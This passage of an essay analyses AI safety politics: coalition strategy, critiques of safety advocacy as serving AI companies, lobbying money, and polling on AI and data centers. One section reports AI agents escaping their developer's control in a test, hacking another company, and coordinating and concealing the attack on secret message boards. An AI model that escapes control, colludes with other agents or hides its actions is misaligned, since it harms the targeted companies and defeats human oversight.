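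Both sides may be overestimating the effects of political attention. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less likely to engage in political action and less supportive of extreme petitions. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that fear for jobs will lead to mass protests, but it is also some evidence against Leicht's worry that politicizing AI will push policy toward extremes. The study concerned economic messages, so anger about children or data centers may have different effects.

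### Conflationary alliances

Capture can go unnoticed when allies use one word for different things. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a group that depends on this ambiguity a *conflationary alliance*. Critch's *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023) drew on about 30 long conversations, mostly with academics, about what they meant by "consciousness". They gave 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake and knowing where one's limbs are. Nearly everyone considered consciousness valuable, and more than 80 percent of those who heard the other answers seemed surprised. The numbers are rough because the conversations were informal and Critch reported them from memory.

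Critch's *Conflationary Alliances* argues that an alliance around a word grows with the number of meanings people attach to it. A clear definition would divide the members, so an alliance that lasts tends to resist definition, sometimes deliberately and sometimes out of habit. Critch suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work this way. A parent may call an AI system safe if it won't encourage self-harm, while a safety advocate may mean that it won't escape human control. Both can applaud a speech demanding safe AI and not notice their disagreement until someone drafts a bill. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium would last until a law ensures, among other things, that AI is "safe and effective", and Transformer notes that the bill defines neither word. The whole coalition can support that clause today, but the date on which construction resumes would depend on whose definition won.

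But broad alliances don't have to rely on confusion. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists both knew what closing on Sundays meant. The philosopher John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different beliefs support the same principles for their own reasons. Critch thinks such strategies tend to produce conflation but don't have to, and tries to join a conflationary alliance only when willing to say openly that its members mean different things and that all the meanings deserve attention. Safety advocates could likewise tell parents that age checks wouldn't address loss of control, and still ask them to support audits. Some parents would refuse, but it is better to learn that before the bargaining starts.

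A LessWrong commenter is wary even of candid alliances. The commenter thinks the policies that would substantially help are as drastic as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight AI chips, and that politicians will adopt such policies only if they understand what superintelligence is. The commenter also thinks talk about present harms makes that harder to explain.

### Radical flanks and borrowed blame

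Leicht also expects experts to take the blame for a movement's mistakes. Most people haven't followed the quieter arguments about AI safety, so protests would shape their first impression of the field. The attack on Altman's home could shape it too, because opponents can use the suspect's reported posts in PauseAI's forum to link the movement to the attack.

Leicht also worries about the public's credibility. Senators rejected the moratorium on state laws partly because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. If donors had spent the previous year building a movement, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the angry phone calls as *astroturfing*, an organized and funded campaign posing as a spontaneous one. Sherman replied angrily under Leicht's essay that no small group in San Francisco gets to decide who talks about a danger to people's families. Leicht answered that he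 welcomed public engagement and objected only to incubating it. If people already care as much as Sherman thinks, there is less need to build them a movement, though people who care a great deal can still need an organizer. The risk of being accused of astroturfing is a good reason to be open about who is paying.

Defenders of radical campaigns often appeal to the *radical flank effect*, which is how a movement's radicals affect its moderates. It can be positive, when radicals make moderates look reasonable, or negative, when they discredit the whole cause. Leicht accepts research suggesting that moderates can benefit if people see them as clearly separate from the radicals, but he doubts that anyone would see a separation in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both. In March 2026 Leicht added that the pause has no friendly moderates to benefit. The idea behind the data center bill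 was called "idiocy", and Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected it entirely within hours rather than propose a milder version.

But the same essay predicts that lawmakers with their own AI proposals will condemn the moratorium to prove that they aren't against technology or growth, which is roughly how a radical flank is supposed to help. Leicht wants transparency rules, then independent audits, then narrow fixes for whatever the audits find, and these all look very mild beside a national construction ban. He is more persuasive when he argues that moderate politicians looking for a popular message would borrow the one about jobs and not the one about extinction.

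### Narrow groups instead

Leicht wants organizations that each speak for one constituency or issue, rather than a movement. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress by working on legislation against child sexual abuse material. He suggests similar groups for workers and for artists. A group with a narrow purpose is harder to capture, and if it embarrasses itself, the damage is less likely to spread to safety organizations. It can still give them political support in particular fights.

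Leicht thinks a slightly wrong law on frontier safety can do harm, so he would keep the subject out of public view while experts and companies negotiate. On issues that will become prominent anyway, such as jobs, he would give populist politicians workable ideas in advance, for example a higher corporate income tax instead of a special tax on AI use. He concedes that this delays the public's say, and the objection troubles him deeply. It is a serious objection because the public would bear the consequences of a bad bargain.

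Narrow groups are also easier to satisfy one at a time. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) warns that a federal preemption bill would be hard to kill if its provisions were strong enough to convince child safety advocates. A group that works only on child safety would have good reason to accept such a bill, regardless of its effect on state laws on frontier models. An organization of artists campaigning over copyright is the kind of ally Barnett warned against. Leicht's plan protects safety advocates' reputation, but it doesn't ensure that their allies will ask for the right laws.

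### What distance predicts

If Barnett is right, the laws that artists, parents and neighbors win will mostly restrict data or particular products, leave frontier training unrestricted, and be hard to replace. A popular law that slowed the most dangerous AI work would be evidence against his view, especially if legislators later improved it.

If Leicht is right, broad coalitions would be much better at killing bills than at passing them. When negotiating a law, they would first give up limits on internal development and provisions for a treaty, because only safety advocates need them. Frontier safety laws would make more progress while few voters are paying attention, and would become harder to write well as AI becomes a campaign issue. Opponents would also use protesters' conduct against expert groups that have no connection to them. His prediction that narrow groups will remain useful to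 safety advocates is the least certain, because a child safety group that has won a good child safety law may see no reason to keep supporting audit requirements.

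## The case that safety advocacy serves the AI companies

Many critics of AI companies want no alliance either. Barnett and Leicht fear that a wider opposition would pull safety advocates off course. These critics think that safety advocates already help the companies, whether they mean to or not. They make four claims:

- Talk of extinction advertises AI by making it sound immensely powerful.
- It draws attention from the harm AI is doing now.
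- The rules that safety advocates want protect large companies from competition.
- Safety organizations share money and staff with the AI laboratories.

A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other three. Critics often make all four at once, which is partly why the argument has gone on for so long.

### The pause letter and its critics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of large language models. Within days, all four rejected the letter. In the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the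 letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. According to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

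The two sides agreed on watermarking, but the four researchers objected to the letter's account of who was to blame. Describing the danger as a "powerful digital mind" leaves out the company that sells it. Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute.

Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Unlike the March letter, which had asked companies to stop something, the May statement made no specific request of anyone. Critics noticed that an executive could therefore sign it without giving anything up.

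In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown in AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

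### Extinction as advertising

A company that warns that its product could end the world is also telling people that its product is extraordinarily powerful. Bristow and colleagues say such warnings could help the company by bringing good publicity, attracting recruits who want important work, and encouraging investors and governments to join a race. The AI Now Institute goes further in *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of its 2025 report, arguing that the people most vocal about existential risk have "done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. It calls this a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people want it.

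Part of that argument depended on AI systems being weak. The chapter criticized warnings for portraying flawed systems as all-powerful, and cited a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence. In November 2025, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* made a similar argument against recent predictions of superintelligence.

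AI capabilities in 2026 have made that premise outdated. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, discovered thousands of serious security vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped the company's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had planned the attack and tried to cover it up on secret message boards they had built. None of this proves that AI will cause extinction, but critics can no longer dismiss the warnings on the ground that the systems can't do much.

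The arguments about corporate power don't need that premise, and they get stronger as the systems improve, because a handful of companies have more power if they control very capable AI than if they control a mediocre chatbot. AI Now's staff have mostly argued this way since the summer. The summaries in AI Now Institute's *Press Archives* show that in November 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was still contrasting real safety concerns with "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommending established risk assessment methods instead. In October her colleague Boyan Milanov blamed the agents' rogue behavior on companies that hadn't followed standard cybersecurity practice. A safety advocate could fully accept Milanov's point, since a company that can't contain its agents today is unlikely to contain better ones.

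Evidence that the warnings work as advertising is thin. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler account of the boom, in which ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the resulting rush made people worry. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell in the days around the executives' warnings. One bad week on the stock market doesn't settle the matter, but it counts against the idea that the warnings work as advertising. It is also hard to see Jacob Coxon as promoting the companies, since he resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

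Some critics think the industry invented the whole idea. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes it as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". But Bristow and colleagues trace the safety community's concerns to mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, long before AI companies of this kind existed.

Still, a sincere and accurate warning can benefit the person who gives it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He may be right, and saying so may also help Anthropic recruit. Safety advocates can reasonably answer that they should still warn about a real danger, but that because warnings can help the companies, each one should also say what the companies should be required to do about it.

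### Attention to present harms

The claim about distraction is the easiest to test, at least among ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times so that they differed more in content than in tone.

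Participants then rated what AI might do. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realized that their question about AI's "capability" to cause harm mixed up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so they added separate questions. The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

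| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that only just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The drop didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

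The effects are small, and the participants were volunteers from a paid survey site who read a few headlines and answered questions in the same session. Months of alarming news might have a different effect. But *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a defense of safety advocates, points out that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias she had probably pushed against the paper's result.

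The bigger limitation of these experiments is that many critics were concerned about editors, funders and legislators, who have to choose what to prioritize, rather than ordinary readers. A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a committee that spends its only AI hearing on one of them doesn't hear about the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple hypothesis of individual distraction, but leaves open the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

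Safety advocates have also disputed the claim that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interest in extinction during 2023 probably hadn't drawn attention away from current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that companies' communications show strong concern about immediate harms, because those can damage their brands. Agreements that OpenAI used to restrict criticism also covered every kind of harm, which would be surprising if the company were trying to steer the conversation toward extinction.

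By the fall of 2026 it was hard to argue that present harms lacked attention, and Lennard's complaint about timing depends on their getting a great deal of it. AI Now's concern is now more about who takes part in the discussion. When The New York Times convened experts in October to discuss rules for AI companies, AI Now's Kate Brennan pushed the conversation "away from abstract risk", in the institute's words. A roundtable has a fixed length, so the two topics do compete for attention there, at least.

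### Rules that favor large companies

Complying with a regulation often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so an established company may welcome rules that its challengers can't afford. Critics on the left have made this argument about AI for years. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) treats the companies' control of both narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law. On the right, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same argument, claiming that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

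Bristow and colleagues record another version, in which companies call for regulation of hypothetical superintelligence to avoid regulation of the products they already sell. The objection here is that the rules are too light on large companies, which is nearly the opposite of the other version's objection that they are too heavy for small ones.

Whether safety regulation protects large AI companies from new competitors depends on the rule. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such laws usually cover only frontier models, so they have little effect on small startups. The company with the most to lose is one just large enough to be covered. But Amodei now wants "more serious and binding regulation", and Anthropic has proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments. A newcomer would then need billions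 of dollars and a government willing to let it deploy its models. The critics have a stronger case here, which is awkward for safety advocates because many of them want binding rules most.

The text of Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) mostly counts against the charge that safety advocacy protects AI companies' existing products. It accepts that a strong federal law could override state laws on specific matters, such as testing frontier models for catastrophic risks, but it would leave other state laws and lawsuits alone. A company that complied with the federal rules would get no immunity from liability under state law. A company trying to shield its products would have asked for that immunity and for a federal law that overrode state laws broadly. The framework is only a proposal, though, and it doesn't show how hard Anthropic would fight for those clauses in a negotiation.

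If safety rules helped large AI companies in general, one would also expect their executives and investors to fund support for the rules, but many are funding the opposition. The rules may still suit Anthropic and hurt its rivals, which is a narrower and more plausible accusation than the usual one.

### Money and staff

AI companies and their founders have funded safety advocacy. The Musk Foundation was the largest listed donor to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, later signed the institute's letter asking for a pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's best model. Critics have also objected to Open Philanthropy's funding. Bristow and colleagues cite Politico's 2023 reporting on the foundation, which funded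 AI policy advisers in Washington.

The sums in 2026 are much larger. On February 12, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. By June 30, the group claimed to have raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's super PACs. Anthropic's gift was less than a quarter of the total. Such nonprofits can generally keep their donors' names private, so outsiders can't easily tell who gave the rest.

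Leading the Future is on the other side. Its backers include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on candidates who prefer lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after giving $10 million to each of two affiliated groups.

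The two networks opposed each other in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores ran for the Democratic nomination on a promise to regulate AI companies. By February, a super PAC backed by AI billionaires had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Bores lost, but both networks did well in other races. Figures posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu show that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only one had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These records are poor evidence of what the money achieved, because they suggest that both groups mostly pick likely winners.

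Public First Action's first advertisements praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting export controls on AI chips, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Blackburn campaign is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety advocacy distracts from present harms, since a safety group was paying to publicize one. The Ricketts campaign supports the critics' case. AI Now had argued a year earlier that warnings about existential risk feed an arms race with China and increasingly aggressive export controls, and a safety group with $20 million from an AI company was now praising a senator for supporting such controls. Safety advocates have their own reasons to want fewer places where somebody can train a dangerous model, but AI Now correctly predicted that their advocacy would promote export controls.

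None of this shows that Anthropic decides Public First Action's positions, but the funding may influence what the group avoids. If the group hopes for another $20 million, it has a reason not to campaign for a pause in frontier training, or for any rule that would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. A public dispute between the two over a particular provision would be good evidence of the group's independence.

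Other safety campaigners share the critics' suspicion of this money. At an event in New York, Humans First promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies. Anthropic is on the list, according to Spitfire News.

People also move between the AI laboratories and the organizations that check on them. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind announced that they were leaving for METR, a safety organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR's researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A critic could fairly object that a company shouldn't choose its own investigators, especially from among its employees' friends and former colleagues. But these investigators wrote 91 pages showing that the attack was far bigger than anyone had suspected. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the attack felt more than halfway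 to a "full-blown AI takeover".

The movement of people from AI safety into the companies may matter more than movement the other way. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that safety ideas help recruit staff for the companies causing the harm. Someone who joins a company to make its models safer also helps it build and sell them. Safety advocates usually answer that somebody will build these systems anyway, so it is better for careful people to be involved. AI Now regards the assumption that another company will build them if one doesn't as a myth that excuses everyone involved.

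### How far the camps disagree

An older dispute between AI ethics and AI safety lies behind these accusations. Bristow and colleagues think the two camps would have different priorities even if they agreed on the odds of AI escaping control. Safety researchers tend to reason in utilitarian terms and give weight to future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. The two groups also come from different disciplines and have often had little contact. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found evidence of a structural divide in research networks.

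The two camps still agree on many things. Both think that technology companies rarely take ethics seriously, that competition pushes companies to cut corners, and that the law should hold them to account. Members of both have signed letters asking for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes and for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. The hostility seems out of proportion to the disagreement over policy. It was bad enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references, and the names of everyone who commented on their drafts, because of the "sensitivity of the topic".

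The factual disagreement has narrowed for some people on the left since the summer. Futrelle's advice in The Nation was to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". A writer for Common Dreams argued that recent cybersecurity incidents had made the danger concrete, and called for democratic control of advanced AI to be a central progressive demand, alongside the issues of jobs, children and concentrated power. AI Now has avoided talk of extinction. On October 19, 2026, it and the media organization More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani urged public officials to hold AI companies accountable.

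According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers want safety advocates to acknowledge, as a condition of working together, that talking about existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real, and so helps enable the harm those companies do. Safety advocates could acknowledge this without changing their minds about extinction. It would be harder for them to give up the companies' money, especially while Leading the Future is spending against candidates they support.

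## What opponents of AI companies say they want: the survey evidence

McCoy thinks that jobs, surveillance and data centers are symptoms of one problem. If so, people who distrust AI companies should support strict rules for the most powerful models more strongly than others do. A pollster could check this by asking the same people how much they trust the companies and whether they support a particular frontier safety rule, then comparing the answers. None of the surveys below includes that comparison, but a few come close.

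### Choosing between rules for AI

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most careful of these surveys. In December 2025 the two political scientists surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between randomly generated combinations of features. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

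Because the computer mixed the features at random, the safety proposals were, on average, like the innovation proposals in every other respect. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the aim itself. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated all three effects together with a regression:

chance of choosing a proposal = 0.437 + 0.125 × safety − 0.029 × technology firms + 0.029 × international

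People chose a national, government-written proposal to promote innovation about 44 percent of the time. Changing its aim to safety added 12.5 percentage points to that share. Letting technology firms write it subtracted 2.9 points, and making it international added 2.9.

By the same formula, people would choose a national safety proposal written by technology firms about 53 percent of the time, well ahead of the government's innovation proposal. Among Americans alone, the gap is wider, at 57 percent to 43. People cared much more about a rule's purpose than about keeping companies from writing it, which would be surprising if hostility to the companies were driving the demand for regulation.

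The preference for safety was strongest in Britain (22 points) and Germany (21), and fairly strong in the United States (17). In India and China it was small and fell just short of statistical significance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which should worry advocates who want a treaty. The ratings showed smaller effects than the choices did. A safety aim raised a proposal's rating by only about a fifth of a point, and even proposals with less popular features averaged above the midpoint, so people seem to like most kinds of AI regulation.

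Lundgren and Tallberg also asked participants whether AI requires regulation and how much confidence they had in technology companies. The correlation between the answers was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who trusted the companies were very slightly more favorable to regulation, the opposite of what McCoy's view implies. Pooling seven countries could hide a relationship within each of them, but a regression that allowed for differences between countries also showed no clear link between trust and support for regulation.

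Distrust may still matter indirectly. People with less confidence in technology companies were more likely to see AI as a risk (a correlation of −0.37 between confidence and perceived risk), and people who saw AI as a risk put more weight on safety in the experiment. Distrustful people also more strongly preferred rules made by government to rules made by companies. So distrust seems to affect who people want to make the rules more than whether they want rules.

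None of this is much evidence about frontier models, because "safety" covered too many things. Participants read about AI replacing workers before the workplace questions, about bias and privacy before the policing questions, and about arms races and human responsibility before the warfare questions. Someone who chose safety every time may have wanted protection from layoffs and facial recognition. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on responses from more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, has the same ambiguity. Two-thirds didn't trust AI to be safe, but their main reasons were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors and too little control or regulation. Safety advocates share the worries about misuse and lack of control or regulation, but they don't mean factual errors when they call AI unsafe.

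### Support for a specific safety rule

A poll of Oregon voters by the firm DHM asked about policies closer to real legislation. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported that 89 percent wanted to require safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models, and 66 percent supported temporarily blocking the construction of AI data centers.

OPB didn't report how many people supported both the construction ban and the safety tests, but we can work out a minimum. Only 11 percent of voters didn't support the tests. Even if all of them wanted the ban, 55 percent of voters would still want both. So at least five in six supporters of the ban also support testing powerful models. This is good evidence that people who want to stop data centers don't object to a frontier safety rule.

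It is much weaker evidence that hostility leads to support for safety tests. By the same arithmetic, at least two-thirds of the voters who didn't support the construction ban also wanted the tests. Nearly everyone likes the idea, including people who accept the data centers. The question also apparently didn't specify what the tests would look for.

According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 61 percent of American adults opposed new data centers in their area in June and July 2026, up from 49 percent in February and March. This was the largest shift on any AI question in the center's surveys, yet the share who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. This suggests that opposition to data centers wasn't spreading to AI policy in general, although four months is a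 short period and a figure that is already so high has less room to rise.

*Pulse*, a survey series on American attitudes, is more encouraging for an alliance. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* reports how far people agreed with several positions on AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement averaged 1.4 for concern about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy, and 1.2 for the view that AI poses significant danger. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. The public doesn't seem to share much of the professional feud between AI ethics and AI safety. This fits the experiments in which headlines about extinction didn't make people dismiss immediate harms.

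### Concern without priority

People may agree that a danger is worrying without caring enough to act on it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. They also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60 percent, in this and other polls.

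On those numbers, loss of control looks as promising a campaign issue as unemployment. But when the same researchers later made Americans choose between messages that might move them to act, jobs came first and existential risk last. The two results are compatible. It costs nothing to tell a pollster that one is concerned about losing control of AI, and a person can be concerned about a dozen things. (The extinction messages also described something more extreme than loss of control, so some people may have worried about one and not believed the other.)

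In 2025, AI as a whole was also a lower priority for people in the five countries than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This ranking is probably out of date, because Americans have since become much more aware of AI, and Seismic's fieldwork took place a year before the Hugging Face attack, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine. The distinction between concern and priority still applies.

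Everyday harms also rank near the top in other surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas. People who expected harm outnumbered those who expected benefit by the widest margin on privacy and data security (63 points), followed by children's safety online (50) and jobs (46). Medical research was the only area where more people expected benefit than harm. *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.), a study of 16 concerns, found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. Many safety advocates also fear that AI could help somebody seize or keep power, so authoritarian control may be more useful common ground than extinction. Most participants in that study were at least as worried about society as about themselves, which suggests that campaigners don't always have to start with people's own jobs or children.

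Distrust of the AI industry is common, but "Big Tech" is a poor name for what people distrust. In Seismic's survey, 42 percent thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder) cites a survey in which only 7 percent of voters trusted technology chief executives to make decisions affecting their lives. Yet Americans like several of the companies those executives run. In a December survey of 4,655 people by Blue Rose Research, published by Climate Power (2026), Google's favorable ratings exceeded its unfavorable ones by 58 points and Amazon's by 56. The net ratings were −7 for OpenAI, −22 for Elon Musk's xAI and −5 for Anthropic, though 79 percent of people had no opinion of Anthropic. A campaign that attacks Google and Amazon may appeal to fewer people than the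 polls on AI suggest.

### Why people oppose data centers

Public hostility is easiest to measure on data centers, so it matters whether people who oppose them are objecting to AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building one in their local area, 48 percent strongly. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. In April, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise.

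AI itself was further down the list. Masley estimates from Gallup's categories that between 14 and 27 percent of opponents mentioned it. The range is wide because Gallup counted "negative views of AI" and specific concerns about AI separately, and the same person could appear in both. Very few answers resembled the concerns of safety advocates. Masley, who worries about advanced AI but has spent much of his time correcting claims about data centers and water, concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centers, though he admits this conclusion would be convenient for him.

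He also argues that opposition to data centers isn't a disguised attack on technology companies, because people who wanted to hurt Amazon could also oppose its warehouses, and warehouses are popular. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed another survey on the subject, has a similar view. According to Harvard's Salata Institute, he thinks Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens.

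In a randomized experiment, researchers at the University of Virginia compared attitudes to data centers with attitudes to warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but when they evaluated a data center they were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Yet when the institute asked people to explain their views, the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment", much as in Gallup's poll.

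One possible explanation is that people who dislike the AI industry are quick to believe the worst about its data centers, and then give the data centers as their reason. People don't always know why they hold an opinion, so an experiment can reveal causes that written answers miss. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) adds some support, reporting that only 8 percent of opponents in one poll knew of a data center near their home, so most of them can't have been reacting to noise they had heard.

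But the Annenberg figures suggest that people who oppose local data centers are not mainly judging AI. Among people who never used AI, 54 percent expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. Yet opposition to local data centers hardly differed between the two groups (64 and 60 percent). If views of AI were the main reason, people who liked it should have been much more willing to live near a data center. Masley is probably right about most opponents, though the industry's reputation seems to make them less willing to give a project the benefit of the doubt. A company could answer many of the objections people wrote down for Gallup by paying for its own power lines and recycling its cooling water.

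### How wording changes the numbers

Polls on nearly the same question have produced very different results. The table gives the share of respondents who said they would oppose a data center near them.

| Poll | When | Who answered | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | November 2025 | 1,000 members of its panel | about 32% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | American adults | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | adult citizens | 49% |
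| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Milltown Partners | published June 2026 | nearly 7,000 Americans | 34% |
| Heatmap Pro | August 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% |

Gallup and the Annenberg center got results 22 points apart in the same season, so the quick change in opinion can't explain the gap. Differences between their questions probably account for much of it. Gallup asked about data centers "for artificial intelligence", and nearly everyone chose a side. The Annenberg center asked about new data centers and let people say that they neither supported nor opposed them.

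Sponsorship may explain some of the remaining differences between polls. Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026) notes that Milltown Partners, which found more supporters than opponents, advises AI laboratories and technology startups. Even so, its poll also produced a result unfavorable to the industry, with 49 percent supporting a moratorium on new data centers and only 16 percent opposing one. The campaign group Climate Power promotes clean energy, and its *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) describes voters as "receptive" to data centers that run on clean energy. In September, Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reported a different figure, 46 percent opposed, from a poll by the consulting group Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Data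 centers were still the least favored of the ten kinds of development in that poll.

Asking people about a list of possible worries inflates the numbers further. In July 2026 Morning Consult polled 2,202 voters for ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, and asked how much several effects of data centers concerned them. Every effect, from noise to taxpayer subsidies, worried at least 73 percent. Heavy water use worried 74 percent of voters, but only 18 percent of *opponents* mentioned water when Gallup let them write their own answers. The Oregon question on safety tests has the same weakness, because it is easy to support a test when nobody mentions what it would cost or delay.

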